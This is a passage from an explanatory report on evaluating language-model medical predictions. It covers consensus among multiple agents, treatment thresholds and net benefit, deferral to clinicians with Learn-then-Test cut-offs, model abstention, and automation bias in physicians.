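2. Three agents, each playing one specialist, analyse the question separately and vote.
3. A coordinator summarises the three analyses in a short report.
4. Each agent reads the report and votes again.
5. A final call reads the revised positions and chooses the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the system with three open models on 1,272 US medical licensing questions and 2,000 Vietnamese medical questions. They recorded the votes before and after the agents read the report. The AUROC in the next table measures how well low agreement identifies wrong answers.

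| Model and questions | Unanimous votes | Accuracy when unanimous | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, US | 81% → 97% | 90% → 85% | 0.69 → 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, US | 90% → 96% | 94% → 92% | 0.68 → 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, US | 56% → 84% | 80% → 71% | 0.67 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B, Vietnamese | 72% → 95% | 80% → 73% | 0.65 → 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Vietnamese | 79% → 91% | 76% → 72% | 0.63 → 0.55 |
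| Llama-3.1-8B, Vietnamese | 41% → 65% | 64% → 54% | 0.62 → 0.56 |

Consultation made unanimous votes more common but less reliable in all six tests. A unanimous vote after consultation doesn't show whether the agents initially agreed. On the US questions, unanimous final answers were right 81% to 94% of the time if the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58% to 63% of the time if they had started with a two-to-one split.

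A lone dissenting agent usually switched to the majority's answer, whether or not that answer was right. It switched in 63% to 78% of cases when it was initially wrong, and in 59% to 72% when it was initially right and the majority was wrong.

To test whether this explains the loss, Nguyen and colleagues simulated the second round of votes. When right and wrong dissenters switched at the same rate, the AUROC was 0.54 to 0.57, as in the real data. When only wrong dissenters switched, it stayed between 0.61 and 0.68, even though nearly as many votes were unanimous. Convergence would therefore do little harm if agents switched only when they were wrong.

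Accuracy did not improve enough to justify the loss. The final answer after consultation was at most about one point more accurate than a simple majority of the first votes. On the US questions, asking one model five times and taking the most common answer was 0.9 to 4.4 points more accurate than consultation and needed fewer calls.

Using three different models did not prevent the problem. A council of all three was unanimous on 40% of the Vietnamese questions before consultation, and 86% of those answers were right. After consultation it was unanimous on 79%, and 74% of those answers were right. The AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.57. Most of the added agreement came from the weakest model, which became more accurate by following the others but no longer provided an independent check. The AUROC also fell, from 0.63 to 0.55, when agents read each other's full analyses instead of a summary.

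Unlike the system Wang and colleagues tested, this one did not keep going until its answers agreed, so a stopping rule cannot explain the loss. Nguyen and colleagues tested models with at most 70 billion parameters on exam questions, so the size of the effect in leading models is unknown.

The remedy is to record every model's vote before any model sees another's answer or a summary of it, and to measure agreement by those first votes. Qwen3-32B had an error rate of 16.7% when it answered every US question. When it answered only the 80% with the most agreement, its error rate was 10.2% if agreement was measured by the first votes and 15.5% if it was measured by the final ones. Stopping when the first votes are unanimous, and consulting only when they are split, also cuts the average number of calls from nine to between 4.5 and 7 and changes accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

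For risk estimates, the same rule means saving each model's original number. If three models give estimates of 5%, 10% and 60% and then settle on 15% after a discussion, a clinician who sees only the 15% won't know how widely they first disagreed.

### When disagreement still helps

Disagreement and agreement are not equally informative. If two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they give the same answer, both may be right or both may be wrong. A second model is therefore useful for exposing errors that the first makes alone. The share of the better model's errors that it exposes is

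1 − (rate at which both are wrong) / (better model's error rate).

Suppose one model is wrong 5% of the time and a second is wrong 10% of the time. Disagreement between them would reveal 90% of the first model's errors if their errors were independent, but none if the second model repeated all of them.

The cases on which models disagree are not always the riskiest. In the opening example with joint failures, the majority was wrong on 17% of unanimous votes but only 2.6% of split votes, because a split vote meant that the joint failure had not occurred. A hospital that reviewed only split votes would have checked the group with the lower error rate. Real cases usually vary more gradually in difficulty, and in both the radiology and consultation studies, answers with less initial agreement were wrong more often.

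Disagreement is most useful when the models answer separately and are about equally accurate. If one is much less accurate, most disagreements only reveal its mistakes. Methods such as MUSE, which average the estimates that agree, should therefore record the estimates they leave out.

### The check to run on local cases

To run this check, a hospital needs labelled cases and each model's separate answers to them. Suppose it tests five models on 300 cases. The best model is wrong on 36, or 12%. All five models agree on 210 cases, and their shared answer is wrong on 24 of those.

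1. **Count the joint failures.** The rate is 24 in 300, or 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 12%. A vote could therefore improve on the best model by at most four points in this sample. If the true joint-failure rate were as low as 5%, the limit would be about seven points.
2. **Put an upper bound on the error rate of unanimous answers.** Here 24 of 210 are wrong, or 11%, and the true rate could be as high as about 17%. If a hospital finds no joint failures among n unanimous cases, the upper limit is still about 3/n, so 100 cases rule out only rates above 3%.
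3. **Compare with the best single model on the same number of cases.** Take the 210 cases on which that model is most confident, after recalibration. If it is wrong on 24 or fewer, the other four models have not made the accepted answers any safer.

This count works for diagnoses that doctors can later confirm. A single outcome cannot prove a risk estimate wrong, so for risk estimates the hospital can take all patients whose risk every model puts below a threshold such as 10%, and compare their average stated risk with the observed event rate. If 200 such patients have an average stated risk of 4%, about eight deaths are expected. Twenty deaths would be a rate of 10%, with an interval of about 6% to 15%, and would mean that the models all underestimate the risk for this group.

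Some shared errors are detectable before outcomes are known. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite in separate prompts. A hospital could ask whether a patient will die during the stay and, separately, whether the patient will leave alive. If two models answer "yes" to both questions, they must share an error. The proportion of such cases is only a lower limit on the rate of shared errors, because this check misses cases where both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

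## Deciding when to act on the estimate and when to defer to a clinician

A doctor who knows that a patient's risk of sepsis is 15% still has to decide whether to start antibiotics. The decision depends on how harmful missing a case is compared with treating a patient who does not have sepsis.

### Where a treatment threshold comes from

Let B be the harm of leaving a patient with the condition untreated, and C the harm of treating a patient without it. If the patient's risk is p, withholding treatment has an expected harm of pB, and treating has an expected harm of (1 − p)C. Treatment is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which happens when p is above

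t = C / (B + C).

If missing a case is nine times as bad as treating needlessly, B = 9C and the threshold t is 10%, as in the example of surgery for ovarian tumours. If the two mistakes are equally bad, t is 50%. Software that answers "yes" whenever the risk is above 50% therefore weights the two mistakes equally, although they are rarely equally bad in medicine.

B should include only the harm that treatment would prevent. If antibiotics prevent half the harm of a missed infection, B falls from 9C to 4.5C and the threshold rises from 10% to 18%. Patients may also weigh the harms differently, so two people with the same risk can reasonably make different choices.

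### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how good a model's decisions are at a given threshold:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t / (1 − t),

where N is the number of patients, TP is the number of treated patients who have the condition and FP is the number of treated patients who do not. The factor t / (1 − t) equals C / B, so it converts needless treatments into the equivalent number of missed cases. Treating nobody scores 0.

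In the second sepsis cohort, 20%, 40% and 60% of the patients given risks of 10%, 50% and 90% by the model had sepsis. At a threshold of 15%, a doctor who follows the model treats the 50 patients with a stated risk of 50% or 90%, of whom 24 have sepsis. The net benefit is 0.24 − 0.26 × 0.15/0.85, or 0.194. Treating all 100 patients gives 0.34 − 0.66 × 0.15/0.85, or 0.224, so the hospital would do better to treat everyone than to follow the model.

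The problem is the group given a 10% risk, whose true risk of 20% is above the threshold. Leaving these 50 patients untreated avoids 40 needless treatments but misses 10 cases of sepsis. At this threshold, avoiding 40 needless treatments justifies missing only about seven cases.

| Threshold | Treat everyone | Model as stated | Model after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.224 | 0.194 | 0.224 |
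| 30% | 0.057 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| 45% | −0.200 | 0.027 | 0.055 |
| 70% | −1.200 | −0.067 | 0 |

The last column replaces the stated risks with the observed frequencies. At a threshold of 30%, this makes no difference, because the doctor treats the same 50 patients either way. At 70%, the uncorrected model does more harm than good, because it leads the doctor to treat the patients given a 90% risk, only 60% of whom have sepsis. The AUROC is the same before and after correction, so it would not reveal this harm.

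A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. Only the thresholds that a doctor might use matter, and a model can be useful at one of them and harmful at another.

### A language model against two intensive-care specialists

Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, drew such curves for predictions of delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to part of the brain that typically occurs 3 to 14 days after an aneurysm bursts. GPT-5.5 Thinking and two experienced intensive-care specialists estimated the risk for 201 patients at a Turkish hospital, 60 of whom developed the condition. They made estimates three times, using data from day 1, then days 1 and 3, then days 1, 3 and 5.

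The model ranked patients about as well as the specialists, with AUROCs of 0.703 to 0.747 against 0.712 to 0.764. This was partly due to the answer format, because the model could state any whole percentage while the specialists chose one of four ranges, which creates ties. When Ay and colleagues sorted the model's estimates into the same four ranges, its AUROCs fell to between 0.666 and 0.724. With day 1 data alone, they could then no longer rule out that the model was worse than the specialists by more than 0.10, their preset margin. The model also never significantly outperformed a simple score for brain swelling on admission, which had an AUROC of 0.716.

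More data seemed to improve the model's ranking, but some patients already had ischaemia by day 5, so the later data could reflect the condition itself. Among the 185 patients without documented ischaemia by then, the AUROC stayed between 0.70 and 0.71.

In the decision-curve analysis, "treating" meant classifying a patient as high-risk, for intensive monitoring or further imaging. GPT-5.5's estimates had a higher net benefit than flagging everyone or nobody, particularly at low to moderate thresholds, and its curves largely overlapped with those of the specialists. Its Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.189 were somewhat better than the 0.209 from predicting the event rate for every patient. Most of the uncorrected models in earlier sections did worse, but this result comes from one hospital and excludes patients who died before day 5.

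The model also gave false reassurance less often, labelling 3.3% to 11.7% of the patients who developed ischaemia as low-risk, compared with 11.7% to 23.3% for the specialists. This was because it used the low-risk label less often overall. Among patients who did not develop ischaemia, it labelled 30.5% as low-risk, compared with about 53% for the specialists.

This caution leads to over-triage, meaning extra monitoring and scans for patients who don't need them. Based on the published rates, in 100 similar patients the model would falsely reassure about three fewer patients than a specialist would, but it would put about 16 more unaffected patients in the moderate-risk or high-risk groups, or about five needless alerts for each additional case caught. The trade-off is worthwhile if missing a case is more than about five times as bad as monitoring someone needlessly, which corresponds to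 a risk threshold below about 16%.

Ay and colleagues also calculated the cut-off that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Of the patients below it, 13% to 18% still developed ischaemia. A cut-off chosen this way ignores the relative harm of false negatives and false positives, so a hospital that wants to monitor everyone with a risk above 10% would need a lower one.

### A high risk and an unreliable estimate call for different rules

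A hospital needs a rule for treatment based on the patient's risk, and a separate rule for deferring to a clinician based on whether the risk estimate is reliable. Many systems combine the two by deferring every case with an estimated risk near 50%, on the grounds that the model is least certain there.

Suppose that a needless treatment counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed case as 9, so the treatment threshold is a 10% risk. For a patient with a 50% risk, treatment has an expected harm of 0.5 and withholding it 4.5, so treatment is the better choice. The choice is hardest at a risk of 10%, where both actions have an expected harm of 0.9. Now suppose that deferring to a clinician adds up to 0.6 units of harm on average, counting the clinician's time and mistakes. Deferral then reduces expected harm only for risks between about 7% and 40%. If the 50% estimate is well founded, the case doesn't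 need deferral, and waiting for a second opinion would only delay treatment.

Deferring the sepsis patients at 50%, as the system in the earlier example did, therefore makes sense only if a missed case and a false alarm are about equally bad.

The calculation holds only if the stated risk is right. If five equivalent prompts give risks from 5% to 60%, or the record lacks a blood result that would normally settle the matter, the system should defer. An unreliable estimate matters most when it could change the decision. With a treatment threshold of 10%, a spread from 6% to 15% leaves the decision open, while a spread from 40% to 70% still supports treatment. Even a stated risk of 2%, well below the threshold, can warrant deferral if the patient is unlike anyone in the hospital's test data.

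A model's own confidence may not be a good signal for deferral. Ay and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for risk estimates and its confidence in each one. About a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of 75% or more were wrong, which is roughly the error rate that level of confidence implies. But confidence barely differed between correct predictions, where it averaged about 74%, and wrong ones, where it averaged 73%. It was also less repeatable than the risk estimates, with an intraclass correlation between runs of 0.53, compared with 0.97.

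### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how well a deferral signal works. The analyst uses the signal, such as the agreement between several models' first votes, to rank labelled cases from most to least reliable. The curve plots the error rate among answered cases (selective risk) against the share of cases the system answers (coverage).

The next table gives four points on such a curve for a hypothetical model that made a yes-or-no diagnosis in 400 cases. The last column is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were 10%.

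| Coverage | Cases answered | Errors | Selective risk | Probability if the true rate were 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 2 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 200 | 8 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 300 | 24 | 8% | 14% |
| 100% | 400 | 56 | 14% | over 99% |

A signal unrelated to errors would give a flat line at 14%. A useful signal gives a curve that starts low and rises as the system answers harder cases. The curve can fall in places if a few errors rank among the most confident answers, because those errors become a smaller share of the total as the system answers more cases.

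If a hospital chooses 75% coverage because the observed error rate there is 8%, the true rate could still be at or above its 10% limit. A true rate that high could easily produce only 24 errors in 300 cases by chance, and picking the best-looking point on the curve makes such luck more likely.

### Choosing a cut-off with Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test is a procedure that allows for this luck. Wang and colleagues use it in ProbeGuard, their system for challenging unanimous answers, in the following way:

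1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate α and the acceptable chance δ that the procedure fails. Here α is 10% and δ is 5%.
2. List the candidate cut-offs before looking at the labelled cases. The table has four.
3. For each cut-off with n answered cases and E errors, compute the probability of E or fewer errors if the true rate were exactly α. This comes from the binomial distribution.
4. Divide δ by the number of cut-offs, because each additional test is another chance to be lucky. With four, the limit is 1.25%.
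5. Use the cut-off with the highest coverage whose probability is at or below the limit.

In the example, the cut-offs for 25% and 50% coverage pass, so the system answers half the cases. To pass at 75% coverage, it could have made at most 18 errors in 300 cases (6%). With a small dataset, every cut-off may fail, because even with no errors a cut-off needs at least 42 answered cases to pass in this example, or 86 if α is 5%.

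For at least 95% of possible sets of labelled cases, the procedure will pick a cut-off whose true error rate is no higher than 10%. This guarantee holds even if the deferral signal is poor, because a poor signal only reduces the number of cases the system can answer. But the labelled cases and the future patients must be independent draws from the same population. A new ward, a new prompt, a model update or several records from the same patient can break this assumption.

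As with prediction sets, the bound holds only on average, so the error rate can be much higher in a small group of patients. Wang and colleagues partly address this by setting separate cut-offs for questions where the first answers were unanimous and questions where they differed. A hospital could do the same for important patient groups if it has enough cases in each.

Learn-then-Test lets the analyst define what counts as an error. If missed cases matter most, the hospital can apply it only to patients the system would leave untreated and count as errors those who turn out to have the condition. The result is a decision about whether the system should answer at all, rather than a prediction set.

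### Whether models hold back when they should

Deciding when to defer to a clinician would be simpler if a model declined to answer whenever it lacked the necessary information. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models, the newest of which was GPT-5, do this on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

In one experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to the prompt, the strongest of which stated that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. GPT-5's average confidence was 81% without a warning and 80% with the strongest one, and its accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%. They interpret the steady confidence of all five models as a failure to recognise uncertainty. This is too harsh, because the questions were complete, and a model that detected this should not have become less confident.

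The other experiment is more informative. The researchers removed the correct option and replaced it with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with high confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 43% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 42% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 76% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 19% | 69% |
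| LLaMA-3-8B | 16% | 83% | 97% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but it gave far fewer wrong answers with high confidence, which the researchers set at 80%. Its average confidence was 12 percentage points lower than on the original questions. Withholding every answer below 80% confidence would therefore have stopped most of GPT-5's errors, even though the model seldom abstained. The cut-off would also have withheld many correct answers to ordinary questions, because GPT-5's average confidence on those was only 81%.

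The replacement option did not quite fit, because the question still contained enough information to determine the answer, but the answer was no longer on the list. Some models might have done better with "none of the above". Neither experiment reproduced the different problem of a patient record that lacks the decisive test result.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, measures guessing on general knowledge questions, some of them about health. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all questions that a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. The rate is 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. In September, before removing questions that had become too easy, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

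This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it can be high even when few of the model's answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and its net score of 67 (correct minus incorrect answers) implies that it got about 12% wrong. It therefore gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly, but those were only 21% of the total. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8%, so a low rate does not mean that a model answers many questions correctly.

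None of these figures measures how often a model will overstate a patient's risk. A model can decline to answer a knowledge question when it lacks the answer, but it can produce a plausible risk estimate for almost any patient.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, according to a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues. Instructions can have the opposite effect. *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026) reports that BODHI, a framework that encourages models to seek context and express doubt, raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. BODHI's developers have tested it only on written cases. Frequent questions are also useful only if the model stops asking when the record is complete, which Jev did not do reliably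 in the triage study by You and colleagues.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Deferral assumes that a clinician will catch what the model misses. Several experiments suggest that advice from a model makes this harder.

Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course assessed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions. The other group received suggestions with clinically significant errors inserted by the researchers, and scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning. Only about 70% of the participants consulted the model. If the errors had no effect on the rest,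 they lowered the scores of those who did consult it by about 20 points.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Hospitals would not tolerate a system that was wrong in 30% of cases, so the size of the effect may be different in practice.

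Correct advice does not always help either. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' scores. Doctors can lose accuracy by accepting bad suggestions and miss a gain by rejecting good ones, so a useful display has to reduce both errors.

### Showing the uncertainty

The best direct test of such a display is a follow-up trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians, who assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Three of its six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green accuracy rating for each case. The second group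 scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The rating was the average judgement of three language models from different families, so the trial does not show that physicians benefit from a model's own stated confidence. It also cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The researchers planted the errors, and there was no particular reason to expect other models to make the same ones. With a real patient, all the models could make the same mistake, and the light would then be green despite the error.

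Explanations have mixed effects. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* gave radiologists unedited advice from GPT-4, including its mistakes. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade-press account of the study, describes three formats for the advice: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, and step-by-step reasoning. The study concludes that explaining the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct errors.

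Other experiments found that explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by simply accepting its answers. When the AI's answer contradicted their own, participants were less likely to adopt it the more confident they had been before seeing it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a system that lets clinicians inspect the evidence behind a prediction. The 16 clinicians became significantly more confident in their diagnoses, but not significantly more accurate.

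A simple display is probably safer than a detailed one. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026), a review, warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex and read the output as simply right or wrong. It recommends relating estimates to the thresholds doctors use. A sepsis tool, for example, could show "risk 20%, treatment threshold 10%" and warn the doctor if the estimate's range crosses the threshold. An unexplained "confidence 74%" beside the risk would make it easy to confuse the probability of sepsis with the model's confidence in its answer.

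### Workload and accuracy on the deferred cases

The burden of deferral depends on who would see the patient anyway. If a clinician reviews every patient, the model is only an adviser, and each suggestion adds work because someone has to check it. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) therefore recommends showing suggestions only above a confidence cut-off, so that clinicians see fewer but more reliable ones. However, a long run of correct suggestions may make clinicians more likely to trust the next wrong one.

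If the model handles some cases alone, the cut-off determines how many clinicians the hospital needs. Suppose it screens 200 patients a day and each deferred case takes ten minutes. At 75% coverage the deferred cases take about eight hours of clinicians' time, and at 50% coverage almost 17. In the earlier example, Learn-then-Test allowed only 50% coverage, so the guarantee would double the workload compared with the cut-off that looked good enough but had no guarantee. A hospital without that capacity has to accept a higher error rate or find a better signal, because clinicians who rush through the deferred cases will make more mistakes.

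Even with enough time, deferral reduces errors only if clinicians do better than the model on the cases they receive. The combined error rate is

coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × clinicians' error rate on deferred cases.

In the example with 400 cases, the model makes 8 errors in the half that it answers and would make 48 in the other half. Deferring that other half to clinicians reduces the total from 56 errors to 38 if they are wrong on 15% of the deferred cases, but raises it to 68 if they are wrong on 30%. Deferral reduces errors only if the clinicians' error rate on these cases is below the model's, which is 24% here. Clinicians' average accuracy over all patients is a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

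Comparing overall performance cannot settle when to defer to a clinician. In the study by Ay and colleagues, the specialists ranked patients about as well as GPT-5.5, so handing them cases at random would have achieved little. In a trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan, reported by Managed Healthcare Executive, those with access to a language model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The model alone scored higher than both groups, but the physicians who used it did better than the model in about a third of the cases. Deferring such cases would help if the system could identify them in advance.

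A hospital can measure how accurate clinicians are on both answered and deferred cases by giving them a random sample of each, without the model's estimate, and comparing their decisions with the outcomes. Clinicians should record their own judgement before they see the model's, since a wrong suggestion could otherwise influence the people meant to catch it.
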